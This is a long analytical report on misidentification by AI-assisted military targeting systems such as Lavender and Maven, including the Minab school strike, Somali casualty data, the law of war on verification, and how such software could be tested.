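A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". He objected that this taught the software to look for civilian patterns of communication. A rescue worker calls colleagues, drives towards explosions and talks to the police. Once the training data labels such people as operatives, others who behave like them get higher scores, even if they have no connection to Hamas.

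*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software gets a few confirmed militants and a large population of unknown status, then scores everyone by their resemblance to the confirmed cases. The paper draws on the earlier journalism, so it doesn't independently confirm how Lavender works. The method is respectable, but in its usual form it assumes that the known cases are typical of all the cases it should find. That is doubtful here, because B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If most of the known militants were senior, the software would have searched for junior operatives using patterns learned from their commanders.

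Relatives, aid workers and police can share much of a fighter's pattern of life. A fighter's mother may call him every day, and an aid worker may visit the same villages and carry large containers. In the 2021 Kabul strike, people, not software, mistook an aid worker for a militant. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates the problem with a fictional man called Christo, whom software scores seven out of ten, just enough to count as an enemy soldier. The evidence includes social media contacts in the opposing army, six calls to its members and three trips near one of its bases. All of this could follow from having a brother who serves there, so the items aren't independent evidence, and neither are the rifles and convoys at a wedding.

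Thresholds also become outdated as a war changes. The reported check of Lavender took place about two weeks into the war. The target list grew a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza and, according to one source, fewer civilians remained in the north. Fewer civilians would raise the proportion of militants among the people there, but the war also changed how people behaved. People fleeing bombardment change addresses, lose their phones or lend them to relatives. If Lavender used features like those in the 2021 book, civilians would have come to match its profile of a militant more closely.

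Precision could fall within months even if no one changed the software or the threshold. In an invented example, a system marks 37,000 people, of whom 33,300 are militants and 3,700 are not. If deaths and departures then halved the number of militants above the threshold, and displacement tripled the number of civilians above it, the list would contain 16,650 militants and 11,100 civilians. Precision would have fallen from 90% to 60%.

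Spahr stresses that Raven Sentry needed constant upkeep as conditions and sources changed. His team could compare each forecast with what happened next. But an army that bombs a man at home because he is on a target list doesn't find out whether he was correctly identified unless someone investigates who he was. If it records him as a militant because he was on the list, and later trains the software on that record, any misidentification becomes part of the training data.

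## Strike investigations and civilian casualty records

People sometimes find out whom a strike killed because survivors talk to reporters, researchers collect the names of the dead, or, occasionally, an army publishes an inquiry. This work can establish that an attacker misidentified a target. It is usually harder to establish whether software contributed, because armies seldom disclose which tools they used in a given strike.

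### Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot shootdowns of friendly jets in 2003 are a clear example of a machine misidentifying its targets. In March, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado that the system had misidentified as a missile. The same error on 2 April brought down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The aircraft hit by Patriot missiles belonged to the same coalition as the missile crews, so nobody disputed who the victims were. Investigators could compare the system's label for each aircraft with what it actually was, as engineers do in a field trial. This is rarely possible when the dead are strangers in enemy territory. But the losses are a poor guide to how well a system recognizes people, because the Patriot searches the air for missiles.

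### A vehicle near Barisha, 2019

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press when helicopters attacked their vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

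*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) combines Barakat's interview with the American broadcaster NPR and the account of the raid in Manson's book. Most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

If the men were farm labourers, people probably made the misidentification, not the software. Maven detected a vehicle that was there, so engineers would score the detection as correct. As far as anyone has reported, people then decided that the vehicle was a threat. But without the software, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. A tool that finds more objects gives people more chances to misjudge them, even if every detection is correct.

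The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results, so the US has not officially accepted that the men were civilians. Maven's role became public only in 2026, and the published accounts don't give the label or confidence score that the software assigned to the vehicle.

### Water containers in Kabul, 2021

In August 2021, American forces in Kabul watched an aid worker load containers of water into his car and mistook the water for explosives. They killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, in a drone strike.

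Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* goes beyond these well-established facts and suggests that algorithms may have contributed to the strike. Systems like Maven could search surveillance video for behaviour that resembled the preparation of earlier car bombs, and the article describes a "very real possibility" that software matched the loading of the car to such a pattern. It suggests the same explanation for an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and three of her granddaughters after the family had loaded water jugs into a car. But it acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how those targets were selected, so the role of software in both strikes is conjecture.

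The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigated the Kabul strike, cited confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Just Security calls this a common problem with AI. People are also prone to it without AI, and an analyst who expects a car bomb can mistake a water jug for explosives.

The match was weak evidence, whoever made it. In a hypothetical city of 100,001 cars, one carries a bomb, and the drivers of 1,000 others load heavy containers on a given day. Even if the bomber is certain to load containers too, a car whose driver does so has only about a one in 1,000 chance of carrying the bomb.

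### The school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

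The death count took months to settle. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and in April the local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, at first counted at least 152, because it accepts names from a government list only when independent sources confirm them. It has since identified 157 people by name.

The school stood on the same block as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, on land that had once been part of the base. The table shows how American records of the site came to differ from the site itself. It draws on satellite analysis in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and The New York Times (2026), and on a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises.

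| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The future school and the base still form one compound |
| By 2016 | A barrier separates the building from the base, and it has its own entrances |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes the changes in an intelligence tool |
| 2022 | New walls separate a clinic from the surrounding buildings |
| February 2026 | The American target record still describes a military site |

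Over the same years, the watchtowers near the building were removed and its walls were painted blue and pink. The Times could not establish exactly when the school opened.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the American database of potential targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. According to the Times, the DIA passed the site, with a code marking it as military, to US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war. Officers there used that entry to produce the coordinates for the strike.

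The analyst's 2019 note never reached them because the tool that held it wasn't linked to the target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

Officers may also have had a more direct warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone did this for Minab.

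### Old data, haste or AI

The first detailed accounts blamed people rather than AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI caused the mistake and thought it unlikely. The officials described it as a common human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, because it could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

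Targets can be misidentified without AI. In 1999 an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, working from outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had checked.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation in which software played a larger part, based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and civilian-harm specialists didn't assess the site before the strike.

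Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence partly to staff cuts. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon had ended its civilian-harm programme in 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten people to one.

The March and September accounts both trace the mistake to an old record, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. Bloomberg's sources also explain why nobody caught the mistake. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells their story, but its headline goes too far. The Pentagon has published no such finding, and Bloomberg's sources named overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

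Maven probably didn't create the error. The database would have listed the school as military anyway, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. A recommendation from Maven could look like independent confirmation, but if Maven took the site's status from the same database, it only repeated an old record and added no evidence about what the building was.

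If both Bloomberg's and CNN's sources are right, officers accepted a system's recommendation and dismissed alerts that the data behind it were old. The published accounts don't establish whether Maven issued those alerts. Haste explains both of the officers' decisions better than overtrust in machines does, though overtrust is plausible given how readily people deferred to a machine's identifications in laboratory experiments. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports a similar view among former officials, who say that the software largely worked as programmed and that the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

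The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that formed part of Maven, is even less clear. The New York Times reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he didn't know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran.

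Better evidence exists, but it isn't public. Logs could show whether anyone opened a recent image of the school, how long reviewers spent on it and what warnings they saw. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. By late October the Pentagon still hadn't said when it would release its findings.

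### A label that went out of date

The failure at Minab differed from those in the radar and camera experiments, where a sensor recorded an object and software gave it the wrong label. Nothing in the public accounts of Minab suggests that software examined a picture of the school and identified it as a naval base. The site had once been part of a base, so the military label was probably right when someone entered it, but it stayed the same after the building's use changed. The missiles then apparently hit the building that the officers had selected.

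A newer photograph might not have helped much. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019, when the separate entrances and the play area already existed. The old picture could probably have raised doubts if someone had compared it with an even older one, or had looked at it without expecting a base. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, and that the first images of a target should only be the start of the work.

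This risk grows with the time since someone last checked each record, and testing recognition software in more climates would not reduce it. Even if few sites change use each year, the errors add up when an army draws thousands of targets from an old database. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one military site in 1,000 becomes civilian each year. After ten years without checks, about 1% of the records would be wrong. If all the targets came from records that old, about 10 of the 1,000 that American and Israeli forces struck on the first day would be civilian, as would about 130 of the 13,000 that O'Connor reports for the first month.

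An accuracy test that took its labels from the target database would also miss the problem, because it would score the school as a correct target recommendation.

Rechecking every target seems feasible. Spending half an hour on recent images of each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent thousands of hours building their target lists. Software could do part of the job, since computer vision is good at comparing two images of the same place.

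Centcom, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, says that the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These changes address the right failure, but Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases itself, so a flag that nobody acts on could be as useless as the analyst's note from 2019.

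### Somalia before and after Maven

Cases like these can't show whether AI makes wrongful strikes more or less common. In November 2026 Shabibi, working with Airwars and The Intercept, tried to get closer to an answer by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the results except deaths per strike, which can be calculated from the other figures.

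| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

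The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be chance. If the true share had not changed, a gap at least this large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike can add a dozen deaths.

A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Even without Maven, looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern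 in the table.

The Nation's *Death From Above* argues that the new flexibility was dangerous because the United States couldn't collect good information on the ground. A senior Somali security official told the magazine's reporter that there wasn't enough intelligence to justify the strikes. Poor intelligence would have caused misidentifications with or without computer vision.

The study also can't separate strikes that used Maven from strikes that didn't. The software may have contributed to most of the 153 or only a handful, and it may or may not have contributed to the harmful ones. Shabibi acknowledges this and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

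The evidence for some of the civilian deaths is also weaker than for others. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* covers nearly 19 years but gives only 91 deaths when it counts just the reports it grades as fair and those the US military has confirmed. The study therefore probably includes reports that Airwars grades lower, unless Airwars has since revised its records. If local reporting improved or worsened after 2017, that alone could change the totals.

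Maven's defenders have answered mostly in general terms. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account includes no figures from the company and no response from the Pentagon. A stronger defence is that civilian deaths might have risen even more under the looser rules if Maven hadn't helped crews see what was on the ground, and the Somali data can't rule this out.

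Shabibi's most careful claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. This is fair, and the burden of proof is on those who say that AI protects civilians. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because this comparison would probably have missed a modest benefit. The headline finding that harm increased after Maven arrived is correct, but it is poor evidence that Maven caused the increase.

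A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months, but the US military may be unable to supply the data. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military later acknowledged his death and sent his family a letter of condolence. Yet when Airwars (2026) asked about AI's role, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

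Even al-Rawi's death may not have been a misidentification. The military called it unintentional, but it would also have been unintentional if he had been standing near a correctly identified target.

### From cases and counts to an error rate

A single well-investigated case can show that a kind of error happens and how it got past the people who should have caught it. Minab gives armies a good reason to check for outdated records, and Kabul a good reason to test whether software or analysts mistake ordinary loading for bomb-making. Neither case can show how often such errors occur, because these strikes are not a random sample. They became known because children died, a survivor talked to a reporter or an author found a new source.

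An error rate also needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. The Patriot losses are unusual in having one. By Brookings's figures for the first 30 days of the war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But there were only nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter. If they fired at all nine missiles, two of their eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Neither figure is the rate at which the system misclassified aircraft, because many flights may never have come near a battery and crews may have caught other wrong labels.

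The share of the dead who were civilians depends heavily on which reports one accepts, even in careful counts that aim to include every strike and so seem to solve the problem of selection. Airwars compiles its Somali records from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents that journalists have obtained, according to The Intercept (2020). It also lists between 3,192 and 4,877 militants reportedly killed in Somalia since 2007, which gives the shares in the last column.

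| Source of the civilian count | Civilian deaths | Share of all reported deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths confirmed by the US military | 5 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Reports that Airwars grades as fair, plus confirmed deaths | 91–167 | 2–5% |
| All local allegations | 244–407 | 5–11% |

The true share could lie outside all three ranges if some of the reported militants were civilians. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, The Intercept (2019) reports, it admitted that the dead included two civilians, a woman and a child. Until then, anyone calculating an error rate from official statements would have counted the strike as a success.

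Official counts also differ in completeness from one campaign to the next. Airwars found that the United States had accepted responsibility for 3% of the most conservative estimate of civilian harm in the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, but for over a third of the alleged casualties in the battle of Mosul in Iraq. Using official counts to compare software across the two battles would mostly measure how willing the military was to admit civilian deaths.

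Even a perfect count of civilian deaths would combine deaths caused by misidentification, whether by software or by people, with deaths from missiles that missed and from strikes in which a commander knowingly accepted the risk to bystanders.

The Somali records are becoming harder to use. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. If the command admits no civilian deaths from those 104 strikes, that won't show how accurately it chose their targets.

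## What law and military policy require before use

The law of war provides only part of the standard needed to judge whether an error rate is acceptable. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to check their targets, governs what they do when unsure, and requires states to review new weapons, but it sets no maximum error rate for software or people.

### Verification, doubt and weapons review

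Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives. This is a duty of effort, so an army that fulfils it and still hits the wrong target has not necessarily broken the law. Sari recounts that negotiators in the 1970s considered a stricter draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets. Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the conference settled on "feasible". What is feasible depends on military circumstances, such as a shortage of drones or the danger to troops who would have to take a closer look.

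Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 sets a narrower rule for objects. When there is doubt, it presumes that things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, aren't contributing to the enemy's military action. The treaty doesn't define how much doubt is enough, and the answers Sari collects differ widely.

| Source | Standard |
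|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the treaty | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Civilian status gets the benefit of "substantial doubt" |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, which rules out "mere speculation" |

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm an error would do. Soldiers under fire from a rooftop can't wait for as much evidence as commanders at a headquarters should have before bombing a parked lorry.

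Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It doesn't prescribe any tests or oblige the state to publish the result. The article clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is debatable whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. It is also debatable how much retraining turns an approved weapon into a new one.

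The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are among the states that never joined the treaty, so several of the wars that supply the evidence on misidentification involved at least one non-party. Sari describes verification as a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) similarly treats the rules on distinction and proportionality as binding on the United States. Customary law is also the main source of rules for fighting irregular forces, because the treaty mainly covers wars between states. Lawyers disagree about whether weapons review is also customary law.

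### Verification by machine

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that passed those checks. The duty applies to each individual target, so although rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, the attacker must still verify that the object on camera is a launcher and not a lorry.

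People make the legal judgment for the Harpy before launch, when they decide which hostile radars belong in its library. The weapon then does much of the remaining work by matching signals to that library. This is fairly simple because the signal is also what puts a radar in the target category. A camera-guided weapon hunting for artillery would match learned visual features, so its reliability would depend on how well those features correspond to the legal category. That correspondence is weakest for irregular fighters. Sari cites the US Law of War Manual, under which being a male of military age does not by itself justify an attack. By that standard, the 20-second check that a Lavender target was a man added almost no justification beyond the software's score.

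The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements and may not delegate them to a machine. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must therefore make sure beforehand that everything it might strike will be a lawful target, throughout its area of operation and for as long as it is active. Sari replies that nobody can verify a particular object before the weapon has found it. The ICRC itself doesn't require people to make every legal assessment in advance, and no autonomous weapon could comply if it did.

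Sari's position fits the text of Article 57 better, since the article refers to "the objectives to be attacked". But the limits the ICRC derives from its position are sensible on either view. Restricting a weapon to certain targets, a small area and a short time reduces the variety of things it can encounter, which makes conditions more likely to resemble those in its tests.

According to Sari, people must take part if they could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. A machine could do all four tasks only if it could verify targets well enough to overcome doubt and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. A commander can't soundly judge either condition without knowing the system's error rate in the place where it will be used.

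Proportionality is also hard to assess, because no one can weigh the harm to bystanders until the weapon has chosen its target. Sari sets out three options: return the decision to a person, let the machine weigh the harm, or have it break off the attack when it detects civilians nearby. The third requires the least judgement from the software but still depends on detection. A weapon that missed 26% of children, as one of the best street-camera detectors did, would often fail to break off when it should.

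The duty also continues until the attack. Britain's military manual requires constant review of target lists, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals make clear that putting something on an approved list doesn't fulfill the duty. These rules are meant to catch errors like the outdated record behind the Minab strike.

### What "adequate" could mean

In the Lieber Institute article, the law professor Charles Trumbull describes a hypothetical weapon that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. The weapon might be acceptable over a front line with no buses, but it would attack about ten of each in a town with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses.

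Trumbull's remedy is to restrict where and when the weapon flies. The operator could use it only at night, when there would probably be no children on the buses, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools. This could prevent most of the deaths in the example, although families may well flee a town at night by bus. The remedy also works only for errors that testers have already found, so an operator whose weapon was never tested on buses would not know to keep it away from schools.

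One possible general standard is that software should make no more errors than a trained person doing the same job. Armies already accept the errors people make, and replacing people with software that makes fewer errors should protect civilians. But hardly anyone has measured people's error rates, and Maven's own team lacked a human baseline. About 31% of the shots that Australian cadets fired in the clear films were at someone without a weapon, so software could match human performance and still be terrible.

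Even if a system has the same error rate as people on each decision, it will produce more wrongful attacks if it targets faster. Every copy of a program can also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas different analysts may make different mistakes.

Another possibility is to require an error rate as low as feasible. This standard is closest to the wording of Article 57, and it gets stricter as technology improves. It is also stricter for an army with satellites than for one with binoculars. But an outsider can hardly show that an army failed the standard without knowing what else it could have done. The lowest feasible rate may also be far too high. Suppose the best software for telling fighters from villagers has a precision of 31%, and the army has no other way to check its answers. The army has then done everything feasible, but most of the people on its list are civilians, so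 the rule on doubt has to forbid the attack.

A fixed ceiling on errors would be much easier to enforce, because the supplier would know the requirement in advance and testers could fail a system that exceeded it. But someone has to choose which error to cap. A cap on the false alarm rate wouldn't guarantee good precision where fighters are rare. Capping the share of wrong targets at 5% avoids that problem, but an army that attacked 5,000 targets a day could still make 250 wrongful attacks daily. Commanders might also treat the ceiling as an allowance and stop looking for avoidable errors once a system had passed. If the ceiling were very low, testers would need a very large test to confirm that a system met it.

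An army could reasonably use all of these yardsticks, because they serve different purposes. It could set an error ceiling for a particular place and type of target to decide whether a system is fit for use there. Even if a system met the ceiling, the feasibility duty would still oblige the army to reduce errors further, and comparing the system with trained people would help decide who should check the results. Sari's objection to a fixed legal threshold doesn't rule out such a ceiling, because an army can adopt a stricter limit as policy without claiming that the law requires it.

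### American policy in late 2026

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Lawfare, a national-security law site, the directive determines which weapons need extra review by senior officials. It neither prohibits nor permits any particular type, contrary to a common belief that it bans some.

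Its testing terms address many of the right problems. Weapons must work as expected in realistic operating environments, against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. They must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for input. After a software change, testers must check that it hasn't weakened the safety features. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must also be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended environment or intended targets change substantially.

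Read strictly, this would apply to a system moved from a temperate country to a tropical one, but a lot depends on who decides what counts as a substantial change. The directive also gives no pass mark, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. So two armed services could run very different trials and both claim to have tested realistically.

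The larger gap is that the directive governs weapon systems, while Maven recommends targets to people who then choose a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can select targets and direct attacks without further human intervention. That would cover a future version of Maven that acted by itself, but not the present one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

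In June 2026, President Trump ordered the 2023 text to be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

A separate scheme is more relevant to Maven's image recognition. In June 2024 the NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models that analyse satellite and aerial images, using a common method of evaluation. Accreditation could spare each user from judging a supplier's claims alone. Its value in a new place depends on whether the certificate states which sensors, regions and seasons the tests covered. A certificate without those details could lead users to trust the model too much, given that West Point cadets changed their answers more readily for an adviser described as extensively tested.

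Meanwhile, the Pentagon has fewer people to do the checking. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing independently of the services that buy the weapons, to cut its staff by about half, to 46. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), government auditors found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70% understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. Realistic trials in several climates take a lot of staff time, though a small office can still set good rules.

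Norway's military manual regulates individual attacks. According to Sari, forces may attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and if they lose sight of a person, they must identify that person again. A drone that lost sight of a man in a crowded market would have to identify him again before attacking.

"More likely than not" is the closest any of these standards comes to a number. A flag from software with a precision of 31% would fail it without other evidence. Some flags can fall short of the standard even when a system's average precision meets it. Suppose 600 of a system's 1,000 flags have high scores and a precision of 80%, while the other 400 have a precision of 30%. The average is 60%, but none of the 400 lower-scoring flags would justify an attack by itself. The standard is also lenient, because if every attack only just met it, nearly half would hit someone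 or something that wasn't a lawful target.

### Emblem tests and local sign-off

Just Security's 2026 proposal would add two requirements to American policy. Testers would run pass-or-fail trials to check that targeting software doesn't recommend a strike where a protective emblem, such as the red cross or red crescent, is present. Before using a system in a new theatre, the commander there would have to sign a statement that its testers had validated it for local aid workers and civilian conditions. According to the article, military training data mostly show combat, so software may treat these emblems as background. Aid convoys can also look military, because they travel in columns, use armoured vehicles and keep in radio contact with armed groups.

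If targeting software withholds its recommendation when it detects a red cross, fighters could paint one on an ammunition lorry. Just Security acknowledges this risk but argues that an enemy's crime doesn't cancel the duty to protect civilians. That argument is convincing for decision support, because analysts can still examine the lorry and use other intelligence to establish that the emblem is false. An autonomous weapon with no one to consult would have to spare every vehicle with an emblem or sometimes attack real ambulances. Sparing them all seems the better rule, although it would give some protection to fighters who misuse the emblem.

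Passing an emblem test would be a reasonable minimum, but most civilians carry no emblem, so it would reveal little about how the software treats a farmer's pick-up. A test limited to the treaty emblems might not even have covered the aid convoy that Israeli forces struck in April 2024, which belonged to World Central Kitchen, an organisation with its own logo. An article in Just Security calls for the ICRC to help set standards for recognising humanitarian organisations more broadly. A painted cross that is obvious to an ordinary camera by day may also not show up on radar or a thermal camera.

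The local sign-off could do more, since it makes a named commander responsible for asking whether the earlier tests apply. But American theatres are very large. Centcom's runs from Egypt to Kazakhstan, and one signature for the whole area would hide differences as great as those that satellite-image researchers found within "Africa". Signing separately for each campaign and season would take more work but be much more informative.

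### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. A draft that the chair of the expert group circulated in June 2026 would ban some autonomous weapons and require the rest to comply with existing law and remain under a level of human judgement and control suited to the context. Sari criticises the draft for not specifying which tasks a machine may perform or how much human involvement each one needs.

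The draft also excludes systems for which people determine the specific target, so it would not cover Maven or Lavender as their users describe them. Some delegations worried about this kind of loophole, in which the rules don't apply to a system because a person rubber-stamps its choice.

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, an announcement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour. The meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status, so any single state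 can still block the next step. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to American and Russian opposition.

One of the main disputes is over weapons that target people. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people directly, along with any whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It argues that a person's status depends on context and values, which a general target profile can't capture. The experiments and insider accounts support this argument for irregular fighters, who may look identical to civilians in sensor data. The argument is weaker for uniformed soldiers in a trench with no civilians present, but even there the weapon would have to recognise someone who was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

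The United States, by contrast, argued in a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service that automating the identification and selection of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible for some uses. The combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew took it for a descending fighter jet. Software also detected the shepherd in the drone video long before the analyst did. A complete ban could rule out a weapon that was safer than the people it replaced.

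But the American argument depends on tests, and no public test shows that an autonomous weapon can reliably tell irregular fighters from civilians. Until one does, the case for keeping such weapons away from people is stronger. If a system later proved reliable at this, states could reopen the question, although a treaty that works by consensus would make that slow.

A ban limited to weapons aimed at people would still leave many civilians at risk. It would not cover a weapon aimed at military lorries, but such a weapon would kill refugees if it misidentified their lorry as a troop carrier.

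## A test that could show performance is adequate

Suppose an army wants to use drones with thermal cameras to find military lorries in a mountain valley this winter. Its software did well in trials in another country, but that is little evidence that it will work in the valley. Most steps of a convincing local test are standard practice in other fields. The test is hard because it needs a lot of data, and because some things would remain unknown however much the army collected.

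### The claim and the conditions

The army first has to write down a claim that the test could prove false. "The software reliably identifies enemy vehicles" won't do, because nobody could say what result would contradict it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, subjective or untestable among the main difficulties in this field. (The guidebook covers systems that act physically and leaves out decision aids for people, so it wouldn't apply to Maven.)

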